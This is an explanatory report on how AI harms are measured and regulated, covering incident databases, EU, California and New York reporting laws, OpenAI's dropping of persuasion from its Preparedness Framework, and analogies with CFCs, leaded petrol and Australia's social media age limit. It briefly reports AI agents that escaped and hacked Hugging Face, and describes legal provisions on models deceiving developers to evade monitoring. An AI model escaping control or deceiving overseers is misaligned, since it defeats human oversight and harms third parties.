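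The falling rate is the fairer test of whether a chatbot's safeguards are improving, but a crisis line has to plan for the total.

Self-driving cars are easier to assess because US regulators require companies to report certain crashes. Reported crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. The industry also publishes estimates of the miles its cars have driven, and McGregor's slides use driverless cars as an example of a technology that is becoming safer per mile as it spreads.

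Fraud losses can be counted, but Mengesha and colleagues still could not classify the trend in deepfake scams, because scammers don't disclose how many people they target and most failed attempts go unreported. Even when a harm is measurable, if exposure to it is unknown, nobody can tell whether the technology is becoming more dangerous or just more common.

To adjust for the growth in AI news, the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's entries into 14 themes and compares their shares of coverage. This removes the effect of the general rise in reporting, but a theme's share can also fall because a bigger story drew more coverage.

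### What researchers find in the databases

Li and colleagues analysed 499 generative AI incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. Malicious use, mostly involving deepfakes, contributed to 198 of them, while AI's resource consumption contributed to three. They warn that sensational and easily understood harms are probably over-reported. People who use AI against the rules at school or work tend to hide it, and companies have little reason to publicise problems they discover during development.

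Li and colleagues' main finding is that generative AI mostly harms people who weren't using it, such as the subjects of fake images. But they caution that the databases are likely to miss some harms that build up gradually, such as addiction, isolation and the loss of critical thinking, which would fall largely on users. The finding is therefore sound as a description of reported incidents, but it might not hold if all harms were counted.

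For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) coded 1,331 AI incidents involving children, most from the OECD's monitor. Sexualisation was the most common harm to individual children, with 316 incidents, compared with 79 for addiction or compulsive use. Jiao and colleagues say this ranking reflects what gets reported publicly, which favours acute events over harms that build up in private.

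The coders also gave each incident a code for its wider effect on society. None of the 1,331 received the code for erosion of trust in public information or the one for societal destabilisation. These harms could still have occurred, because each incident could have only one wider code. If fake nude images of a girl spread through her school and left her classmates doubting every photograph, the coders would probably have recorded only toxic content. Given only the totals, a legislator would see no sign that AI had damaged children's trust in public information.

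*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined what happened after 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database. Many incidents drew few or no formal responses, even when the harm could be traced to a large technology company that had both built and operated the system. Deepfakes by unknown makers seemed to create the strongest demand for new laws. There was also tentative evidence that harmed organisations got more substantive responses than harmed individual users. The sample has all the biases described above, but the results suggest that a traceable cause is not always enough to bring action.

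### What the law requires companies to report

A legal duty to report could reveal harms that companies know about but journalists don't. The EU, California and New York have passed laws that impose this duty for AI. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that had done so. All three laws are narrow, in different ways.

Under the EU's AI Act, a "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of four outcomes:

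- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Act's list closely resembles the OECD's but leaves out harm to communities, the item that could most easily have covered damage to social cohesion. The omission is odd because the Act's definition of systemic risk includes negative effects on "society as a whole". Makers of the most capable models must therefore assess dangers to society, but they don't have to report an incident that harms only society.

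The item on fundamental rights leaves the most room for diffuse harm. In draft guidance published in September 2025, the European Commission gave examples such as recruitment software that discriminates by gender or ethnicity. It proposed limiting the item to significant interference with rights on a large scale. This makes widespread harms more likely to be reportable, since thousands of unfair rejections would qualify but one might not. The Act also requires a "widespread infringement", which harms the collective interests of people in several member states, to be reported within two days, compared with ten for a death. In Smuha's terms, the Act covers collective harm quite well but hardly addresses societal harm.

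Two other conditions narrow the reporting duty. It covers only high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or border control, and general-purpose models with systemic risk, so most voice-cloning apps fall outside it. It also applies only once the company has established that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely, so the law in effect filters out harms that can't be attributed to a system. Mengesha and colleagues add that the reports go to different authorities, none of which has to combine or publish them.

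California's law on advanced AI models, SB 53, is concerned with disasters. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The term covers four situations:

- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and this results in death or injury
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
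- harm results from a "catastrophic risk"
- a model deceives its developer to get round monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is the risk that a "single incident" will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as helping to make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

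The words "single incident" in SB 53's definition would exclude a model that contributed to 60 suicides in 60 different homes, or one that helped thousands of scammers steal $2 billion in total. Both harms are measurable, with identifiable victims and countable losses. SB 53 therefore favours sudden harm on an enormous scale rather than measurable harm in general, and it requires no victim at all when a model deceives its developer.

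New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 with an agreement to amend it, and the amended act largely adopts California's definitions. Its main difference on reporting is a shorter deadline of 72 hours. Mengesha and colleagues describe both state laws as applying to only a handful of developers.

The table applies these definitions to six cases. The legal entries are a reading of the texts, which courts have yet to interpret.

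| Case | AI Incident Database | EU AI Act | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of $15,000 with a cloned voice | Yes | Probably not | No |
| One suicide after months of talking to a chatbot | Yes | Possibly, if the underlying model has systemic risk | No |
| Hiring software that rejects women in several countries | Yes | Yes | No |
| Covert deepfake campaign before an election | Yes, if someone can trace it | Only if a covered system breached protected rights | No |
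| Model deceives its developer, with nobody hurt | Not usually | Not on that ground alone | Yes, if it materially raises the risk of catastrophe |
| Gradual loss of trust in phone calls | No, at most an "issue" | No | No |

Only the last case falls outside all of the laws, but they also leave out several harms that would be easy to count. Mengesha and colleagues doubt that these laws will add much to the public record of incidents.

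### The case for a narrow trigger

A company with a 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident needs to know whether the duty applies to it. It can find out in that time whether somebody died, but perhaps not even in three years whether its chatbot has made people trust one another less. CSET's trained annotators often disagreed about intangible harms even when they read the same articles, so two companies with the same facts could easily reach opposite conclusions, and it would be unfair to fine either of them.

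Broad reporting duties can also overwhelm the regulator. In 2018 the EU's data protection law began requiring organisations to report many breaches of personal data within 72 hours. That September, Britain's regulator was receiving about 500 calls a week about breaches, and its deputy commissioner, James Dipple-Johnstone, said that roughly a third were about incidents that did not need reporting. Organisations had reported them as a precaution. If a law required AI companies to report any contribution to social harm, their lawyers would probably advise them to report everything, and an urgent case could go unread among thousands of trivial ones.

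McGregor also notes that companies need records of their products' failures to improve them, but the same records can help someone sue. A broader reporting duty makes a company write down and hand over more evidence against itself, so it will lobby harder against the bill.

These arguments are convincing for incident reports, but they are a weaker reason to collect no information on slow harms, because officials can easily mistake an absence of reports for an absence of harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists several uses for incident information, including preventing repeats, discovering new risks and helping insurers set prices. Investigators need a detailed account of a single failure, but insurers need to know how often such failures happen, which detailed accounts can't establish.

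Mengesha and colleagues similarly think that incident reports are the wrong tool once a harm becomes very common, as sexual deepfakes have, or when it is too diffuse or private for anyone to report. For those harms they recommend surveys and data from the companies. Their own case study supports this, since OpenAI's single percentage was far more informative about the scale of the problem than the individual cases in the database.

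Legislators could require such figures at regular intervals, without anyone having to decide whether an incident had occurred. California has taken a small step in this direction with its companion-chatbot law, which from July 2027 will require operators to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. But a referral count, like an incident count, rises both when more people use the product and when the product gets better at spotting distress. A more useful rule would also require the number of users and the share of conversations that went wrong, and would specify how to measure them. OpenAI has warned that small differences in measurement can change its figures significantly, so companies that chose their own methods could report very different rates for the same behaviour.

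## How do AI companies choose which dangers to test for?

The companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities before release, and they largely decide for themselves which ones to test for. OpenAI has published its criteria, one of which is that the danger must be measurable.

### Five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy on the most severe risks from its models. OpenAI tests major models for abilities in a few "tracked categories". If a model crosses the "high" threshold in one of them, the company promises not to release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A risk becomes a tracked category only if it meets five criteria:

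- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal pathway from the ability to a severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can find or build tests of abilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm".
- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- **Net new:** nobody could cause the harm at that scale or cost with the tools available in about 2021.
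- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or there is no feasible way to repair it.

Three risks met OpenAI's criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI drew partly on a framework that Meta had published two months earlier. Meta's four criteria are almost the same but don't include measurability, so OpenAI apparently added that one itself.

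OpenAI's list of risks to track used to include persuasion. The company named it as a risk it intended to track in a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, and that December, the first version of its framework set four levels for it. At the highest level, a model could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had said it would not release a model above "medium" risk, so a "high" rating for persuasion would have blocked a release. The company rated several models "medium", including GPT-4o. One test compared a model's arguments with human replies on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. By early 2025, OpenAI's best models ranked above 80% to 90% of the human writers.

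The April 2025 version dropped the persuasion category. OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" but did not explain which criteria they failed.

### Where persuasion falls short

Persuasion is a plausible danger if the harm is a changed election, since experiments have found that a conversation with a chatbot can move voters by several points. But to test for a danger, OpenAI requires a pathway to mass casualties or enormous economic damage. Whether persuasion leads to either depends on what many other people do, such as whether a new government decides to start a war.

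OpenAI had been measuring its models' ability to persuade. It is harder to tell whether the score tracks the potential for severe harm, since no laboratory test can measure how many people will talk to the model. Tests for biological weapons have a similar gap between the score and the harm. OpenAI checks whether a model can supply the information a weapon maker would need at five stages, from the idea to the release, and uses a high score as a proxy for an attack that the testers can't carry out. The gap is probably wider for persuasion, because a novice with a working recipe is closer to causing a disaster than a campaign with a good script is.

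Persuasion most clearly fails OpenAI's severity criterion, which counts only casualties and economic damage. A manipulated election doesn't qualify unless it leads to one of these. Propaganda can contribute to killing on a large enough scale to qualify. In 2018, UN investigators described Facebook as a useful instrument for people spreading hatred in Myanmar, where the army had killed thousands of Rohingya the year before.

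The Myanmar propagandists did this without generative AI, so the same outcome would be hard to count as "net new". But OpenAI's wording could still cover an old harm that becomes much cheaper to cause. Ten million ten-minute calls by people paid $20 an hour would cost about $33 million, which a US presidential campaign could afford but a small extremist group could not. If a chatbot could hold each conversation for two cents, the calls would cost the group $200,000.

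A gradual loss of trust is not instantaneous, but it might be irremediable. Nobody has a proven method of restoring trust, though nobody has proved that it can't be restored. The criterion has a sensible purpose, because a company can safely wait if it can correct its mistakes later. But it assumes that somebody will notice a slow harm in time.

OpenAI seems to have excluded persuasion more because it defines severe harm in deaths and dollars than because persuasion is hard to measure. It created a second list, "research categories", for abilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria for the first list, including some that nobody can rigorously measure yet. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons there, partly because much of the relevant knowledge is classified. Persuasion could have joined them if measurement had been the only problem, but OpenAI left it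 off both lists and cited its definition of severe harm.

OpenAI was also more flexible with self-improvement. It justified tracking this risk by warning of a "hard-to-track rapid acceleration" in AI abilities with "hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences". The company can measure the ability, and sets the "high" threshold at a model that helps each researcher as much as a mid-career engineer would. But much as with persuasion, it can't measure the harm. The best defence of treating the two differently is that self-improvement could weaken the company's control over every other risk.

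### Reactions to the change

OpenAI also argued that persuasion needs solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It supports a technical standard for recording where content came from, and has backed state bills on the subject in Florida and California. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists OpenAI's other measures: rules for how its models should behave, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

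Courtney Radsch, a researcher on AI ethics, told Fortune that the decision "ignores context", because persuasion may be extremely dangerous to children, people who know little about AI and people in authoritarian societies. Her objection applies to any threshold based on total harm, since a harm can ruin some people's lives without causing thousands of deaths. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that detects manipulated media, thought the decision was a mistake because language models are becoming more persuasive.

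Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies lowering the priority of a risk just as their systems approach it. Her concern fits the record, because OpenAI's models were one level below the rating that would have stopped a release. But OpenAI kept the biological risk category, where some of the same models were also rated "medium", so the timing alone is weak evidence of a motive.

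An AI safety researcher at another employer, whom Fortune did not name, defended the decision, saying that persuasion is difficult to evaluate before release and more ambiguous than help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Persuasion is ambiguous because it can also do good, as in research from Cornell and MIT, mentioned in the same article, in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. A company can refuse to help anyone make a nerve agent with little effect on honest users, but it can't refuse to help anyone make a convincing argument, because honest users want that help too.

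### Manipulation returns, without tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet California's law on advanced AI models and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The new document covers four systemic risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behavior" and includes influence operations and election interference.

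The first three risks each have three tiers. With biological weapons, for example, a model reaches the second tier when it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, and the third when it enables an expert to develop a dangerous new one. Harmful manipulation has no tiers. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk "exploratory" because the area is new, and it prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand.

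Novelty is not a full explanation. OpenAI also describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, yet it wrote three of them. The four persuasion levels it wrote in 2023 could at least have served as a draft.

OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to over $1 billion in damage or losses, "arising from a single incident". This threshold is far lower than the thousands of deaths in the Preparedness Framework. Slow damage to trust could easily reach $1 billion. If distrust of phone calls cost each American adult four dollars a year, the total would exceed that amount. But the loss would be spread over countless missed calls, so the words "single incident" exclude it from both OpenAI's definition and California's law.

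A slow harm could still qualify in two ways. OpenAI could decide that it counts, because the definition covers "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm" generally and gives the figures only as an example. Lost trust could also contribute to one sudden disaster. If people ignored health warnings during an outbreak and 60 of them died, the death toll would fit the definition's figures. Somebody would still have to trace the distrust to a particular model, and a company could nearly always deny that link in good faith.

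### What Europe asks for, and what Google and Anthropic do

OpenAI almost certainly added manipulation to its new framework because of the EU's Code of Practice, since California's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention it. The code, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but following it is the simplest way for companies to show they meet the AI Act's duties on systemic risk. The code names the same four risks as OpenAI's framework and describes harmful manipulation as distorting behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or important decision-makers.

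Fortune reported in April 2025 that some members of the European Parliament feared a draft of the code had made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy optional. The final code requires signatories to assess manipulation. They must also consider other risks to society as a whole, but they have much more discretion over which to treat as systemic. A gradual, unintended loss of trust would probably be among the risks left to their discretion.

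Under the code, signatories should also define measurable risk tiers for each of the four named risks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't do this for manipulation, so on this point it appears to fall short of the code it was written to satisfy. The code also treats a risk's speed and irreversibility as strengthening the case for calling it systemic, whereas OpenAI's framework requires at least one of them.

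Google DeepMind has gone further than OpenAI by adding a critical capability level for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches this level if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, likely causing harm on a severe scale.

In March 2026 the company's researchers published experiments with more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed public policy, finance or health with a model, and the researchers recorded whether they then changed their beliefs or acted differently. When instructed to manipulate people, the model could change their beliefs and actions, but the results varied by topic and country. The number of manipulative tactics it used did not reliably predict how well it succeeded, so officials would need to be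 careful about using such tactics as a proxy measure.

Google's tests show that manipulation can be evaluated before release, at least in part. They measure short conversations with volunteers, so Google still has to judge whether a shift in an experiment would lead to severe harm in a real election. It makes similar judgements about biological weapons.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for manipulation. The version adopted in February 2026 covers chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research. An earlier version said that highly persuasive models could be dangerous but that the capability was not well enough understood to include. Like OpenAI, Anthropic relies on usage rules and investigations after release to deal with manipulation.

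| Document | Names manipulation as a risk | Threshold for manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | No | None, after four levels in 2023 |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | Yes | None |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (2025) | Yes | One capability level |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (2026) | No | None |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Yes | Companies must set their own |

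### The rule changes of late 2026

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI made the decision because its agents that escaped in July had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and because it had concluded that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the "critical" threshold for cyberattacks.

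In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promises better monitoring, security and alignment (making AI systems behave as intended) but does not mention persuasion. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, a large amount for one kind of danger. A sudden event with a named victim had changed the company's priorities within weeks, much as such events do in legislatures.

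The old categories were still in use on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the model "critical" for cybersecurity. On 18 November the company described its safeguards from training to release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, after release OpenAI looks for cyber misuse, biological misuse, illicit copying of models and misbehaviour by the models. The news report does not list influence operations, although OpenAI has continued to investigate them.

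By early December OpenAI did not appear to have published the rewritten framework. So far, the changes have left persuasion where it was.

OpenAI may also have fewer people working on such questions. The Financial Times reported in August that the company had disbanded its preparedness team the previous month (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*), but OpenAI says the team still exists.

### Catching influence operations after release

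OpenAI's case for monitoring is strong when someone is deliberately running a campaign, because the harm depends on the operator's accounts, audience and timing, none of which exist when a company tests a model. Investigators can also ban an operator without making the model worse at writing essays. In June 2026 OpenAI reported that it had banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts linked to China that were stirring up hostility to American data centres and tariffs. The operation "achieved basically nothing", according to the headline of PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT*.

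An earlier OpenAI report found that malicious users were mostly adding AI to their existing methods, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details expanding efforts to disrupt malicious use of AI* (2025). That supports the view that AI-assisted propaganda was not yet "net new". But both findings come from the operations OpenAI caught, and the most skilful operations are the least likely to be caught.

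Monitoring also doesn't make testing unnecessary. OpenAI does both for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and investigators would learn from a test before release which kinds of persuasion to look for. Neither method covers operators who use another company's model or run an open-weight model on their own computers.

The Preparedness Framework sets a reasonable standard for judging whether monitoring works. OpenAI accepts monitoring as a safeguard if it stops malicious users before they cause "an unacceptable scale of harm", and promises to measure each safeguard against a set threshold. The framework doesn't cover persuasion, so OpenAI doesn't have to meet that standard for influence operations.

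Counting banned accounts would not be enough, because it has the same weakness as counting crisis referrals. A better test would be to hire people to run simulated influence operations on ChatGPT without telling the investigators, and to send the posts to a closed site. OpenAI already uses its own models to attack its research systems in a similar way. If the investigators caught all 20 of 20 planted operations, they could still be missing as many as 14% of such operations. They would have to catch about 60 in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that they miss fewer than 5%.

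Real operations could supply a second estimate. Suppose that in one year OpenAI finds 20 operations, outside investigators find 15 that used ChatGPT, and ten are on both lists. OpenAI caught ten of the 15 that investigators found, so it probably catches about two-thirds of the total, which would be around 30. The true share is probably lower, because both groups tend to find the clumsy operations and miss the same careful ones.

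OpenAI would also need to publish how long each operation ran and how many people saw its posts before the ban. It aims to warn staff of security alerts in its own research systems within 30 minutes, but the Frontier Governance Framework sets no target for influence operations. An operation found a month after an election has already had most of its effect. The company should also report how many legitimate campaigners it bans by mistake, since a monitor that flags every organised political message as suspicious would score very well on detection.

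Even excellent monitoring would miss influence that nobody is directing. If a popular chatbot slightly favoured one party in its ordinary answers, or made its users a little more hostile to their opponents, there would be no suspicious account to ban. OpenAI's rules prohibit its models from doing this, but a company can only find out whether its models comply by testing them. A good start would be to repeat Google's experiments on each new model, with ordinary instructions as well as manipulative ones.

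## When have diffuse harms been regulated early and measurable ones late?

OpenAI and the legislatures of California and New York have concentrated on AI dangers they can express in deaths or dollars. Governments have sometimes acted without such figures. In 1978 the United States banned most aerosol sprays containing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), years before anyone had detected damage to the ozone layer. But American drivers could buy leaded petrol for more than seventy years, even though doctors knew lead was poisonous and could measure it in blood.

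The two products are useful to compare because Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, played a large part in developing both, and the chemical company DuPont manufactured both.

### The ozone layer

Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a hypothesis about how CFCs could destroy this ozone. Almost nothing breaks CFCs down near the ground, so they drift upwards for years until strong ultraviolet light splits off a chlorine atom. The chlorine takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, loses it to a loose oxygen atom, and can then react with another ozone molecule. One chlorine atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules.

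This harm was very diffuse. No one could trace a case of skin cancer to a particular can of hairspray, and ozone levels vary so much from season to season that scientists could not yet detect a decline.

The 1978 ban passed anyway, largely because it was cheap. Butane, pump sprays and roll-on deodorants already existed, many shoppers had stopped buying CFC sprays, and the manufacturer S. C. Johnson had dropped CFCs in 1975. Refrigerators, foams and electronics factories had no easy substitute, and governments did much less to limit those uses. World CFC production fell for a few years and then rose again. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but not to cuts.

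Two months later Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen from about 300 Dobson units to about 200. (An ozone column of 300 units would form a layer three millimetres thick at ground level.) The finding came from a series of measurements going back to 1957, though people often describe it as a single instrument reading. The team checked the series against a second instrument and another station. NASA's satellite had recorded the low values too, but its software had flagged them as probable errors. NASA's scientists then used the same data to show that the hole covered the whole continent.

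In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the century. The ozone hole must have raised the political pressure, but governments signed before scientists had settled its cause. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the negotiators had deliberately left the hole out of their discussions because nobody had yet explained it. Aircraft measurements tying it to chlorine came out two weeks after the signing.

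Agreement was easier because a few companies could deliver most of the cut in CFCs. DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's supply. It had shelved its research on substitutes around 1980, when new rules looked unlikely, but said in 1986 that it could have them ready in about five years if regulation created a market. An American environmental group had also sued the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had agreed to decide on new controls by late 1987. If DuPont was going to face limits at home, it had good reason to want a treaty that bound its European competitors too.

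The EPA estimated that the protocol would cost Americans about $21 billion by 2075 and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly from avoiding skin cancer deaths. The harm could now be measured, although no one could yet identify its individual victims.

### Leaded petrol

Midgley discovered in 1921 that a little tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, and leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. In October 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died of lead poisoning, some after violent delirium, and dozens more fell ill. New York City banned leaded petrol within days, other authorities followed, and the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, suspended sales the next spring. So authorities almost immediately imposed binding rules on the part of the harm with named victims, as the strict claim predicts.

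The slow harm that leaded petrol could do to the general public did not lead to a ban in the 1920s. At a conference called by the US Surgeon General in May 1925, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public noticed. A government committee then examined 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers, over about seven months. It found no clear poisoning and no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer exposure might have different effects and asked the government to keep studying it.

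For about forty years, most of the research came instead from Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist whose Cincinnati laboratory depended on money from Ethyl, General Motors and DuPont. Kehoe argued that lead occurs naturally in the human body, that healthy people excrete as much as they absorb, and that nobody suffers harm below about 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood. He held that critics who disagreed should produce the evidence. To show that lead was natural, he tested Mexican villagers who lived far from any traffic and found lead in them too, but the villagers cooked in and ate from lead-glazed pottery.

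A blood test could detect lead exposure but not show what level was normal, because there were almost no uncontaminated people to compare with. The geochemist Clair Patterson worked around this by measuring lead in old ice and ocean water, and in 1965 he estimated that Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount. Studies of social media and trust have the same difficulty finding unexposed people.

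Kehoe's rule on the burden of proof is mostly scientific in a laboratory, but as public policy it let Ethyl keep selling its product as long as nobody else paid for the research. The US Public Health Service could have funded that research but for decades chose not to.

Both health evidence and carmakers' need for unleaded petrol helped end the delay. Carmakers planned to meet the Clean Air Act of 1970 with catalytic converters, but lead ruins them. In 1973, 48 years after Henderson's warning, the EPA also ordered a gradual reduction of lead in petrol on health grounds. Ethyl sued, arguing that the agency had to prove actual harm. In 1976 a federal appeals court ruled by five votes to four that a significant risk was enough, which moved part of the burden of proof onto the industry.

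Measurement then sped up regulation. A national health survey found that the average American's blood lead fell by 37% between 1976 and 1980, closely matching the fall in lead used in petrol. In 1982 the Reagan administration was considering weaker limits, and this evidence helped change its mind. In 1985 the EPA ordered refiners to cut lead by about 90%, after calculating that the benefits would be many times the cost. The United States ended sales of leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country still selling it for cars, stopped in July 2021.

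The worker deaths from leaded petrol were measurable, and authorities responded quickly. But a child who lost a few IQ points had no diagnosis, and nobody could tell whether the lead came from petrol or old paint until researchers compared thousands of children. The usual account, that regulators ignored a measurable harm, is therefore only half right.

### Australia's minimum age

Australia passed its social media age limit in November 2024, eight days after the government introduced the bill. Senators gave the public about one day to make submissions. Researchers still disagreed about whether social media causes much harm to teenagers. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt thought it was a main cause of their worsening mental health, while others, such as Candice Odgers, thought the evidence showed mostly weak correlations. More than 140 academics and other experts had signed a letter calling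 an age limit too blunt an instrument.

The law took effect on 10 December 2025. It requires platforms to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts, and doesn't punish children or parents. The best evidence on its early effects is *Early days, early insights* (2026), for which eSafety, the online safety regulator, surveyed the same 803 children aged 10 to 15 just before the law began and about three months after.

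| | Before | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Held an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Agreed that most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Parents unaware that their child had used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Half of the children who gave reasons for still having an account said the platform had not yet asked their age. Most children reported little or no change in wellbeing, but this is weak evidence against the law because few had lost their accounts. If losing an account improved a child's wellbeing by 0.3 standard deviations, a large effect, the average would rise by only 0.03 with about one child in ten affected. The smallest change in average scores that eSafety reported as significant was 0.09.

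Most teenagers also stayed on the platforms in other studies. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) describes research on 408 adolescents, in which more than 85% of under-16s were still using restricted platforms after three months. Daily use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose among those over 16. This may mean the law held back some growth, though older teenagers tend to use social media more anyway. Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) describes a July 2026 survey of 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15, of whom 57 had lost an account but 105 had kept one or made a new one.

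The platforms' own numbers suggest a much larger effect. The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026) reports that 1,536,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts were blocked in the first year. By June the government had counted more than 5 million removals across all platforms, according to AdNews' *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (2026). But Australia has only about two million children aged 10 to 15, and if the survey is right, about 200,000 fewer of them had an active account by March or April. Many of the removed accounts must have been duplicates, dormant, or soon replaced, so the number of removals is a poor measure of how many children are still on the platforms.

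Penalties have come much more slowly than the rule. The government doubled the maximum fine from A$49.5 million to A$99 million. InternetUA's *Австралія готує судові позови проти Facebook, TikTok та YouTube* (2026) puts the new maximum at A$109.2 million, probably because Australia sets fines in units that rise with inflation. But no platform had paid a fine. Stanciuc (2026), in *Social media ban*, reported on 20 October that the regulator was still preparing a Federal Court case over five services, including TikTok and YouTube.

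Supporters could also present the law as the kind of rule voters already accept. The government compared it to minimum drinking ages, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online*. The comparison helps politically, but it treats social media's harm to children as settled, like the harm from alcohol, when researchers were disputing it.

Reddit and a libertarian group asked Australia's High Court to strike down the country's social media ban. Reddit's lawyer called the ban a "profound restriction on political debate", according to AsiaOne's *Reddit blasts 'inept' Australian social media ban as challenge airs in court* (2026), while the government's lawyer called it a modest and justified restriction. The court heard the case in November 2026 and had apparently not ruled by early December.

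### Europe's banned AI practices

The EU's AI Act prohibits a short list of uses, and the first of these bans took effect in February 2025. One ban covers social scoring, which means rating people over time by their behaviour or personal characteristics and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting, or out of proportion to what they did. A city that denied housing to a family because the parents had unpaid parking fines would be a fairly clear example.

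Fears about China's social credit system were a major reason for the ban. There was no record of mass harm from such scoring in Europe, but Dutch tax officials had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of benefit fraud, partly by using a risk-scoring algorithm that took account of nationality. That system was probably not social scoring as the Act defines it, but it gave legislators a concrete example of the harm automated risk scoring could do. Almost no European companies sold social scores, so few people had a reason to fight the ban.

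The Act also bans manipulative AI, but more narrowly than the name suggests. A case has to pass four tests:

- the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques
- these appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision
- they lead someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made
- the decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm" to that person, another person or a group

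A chatbot that tricks a pensioner into handing over his savings would meet all four conditions. A chatbot that uses deceptive arguments to move a million voters by two points each would probably fail the last one, because no voter would have suffered a significant harm. A regulator could argue that the voters are a group, but would still have to say what the group had lost. Like the Act's reporting duty, the ban largely leaves out societal harm, so even this early rule against a diffuse danger depends on injury to people.

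The newer ban on AI tools that undress people, in force since 2 December 2026, is worded differently. The text quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) requires only that an identifiable person has not given explicit consent. It does not require significant harm, so the law in effect presumes harm when consent is missing.

On the same day, the grace period ended for makers of older generative AI systems to start marking their output as AI-generated in a form that software can read. This duty mostly protects general trust in what people see and hear. The maximum fine for breaching it is 3% of worldwide turnover, compared with 7% for the banned practices.

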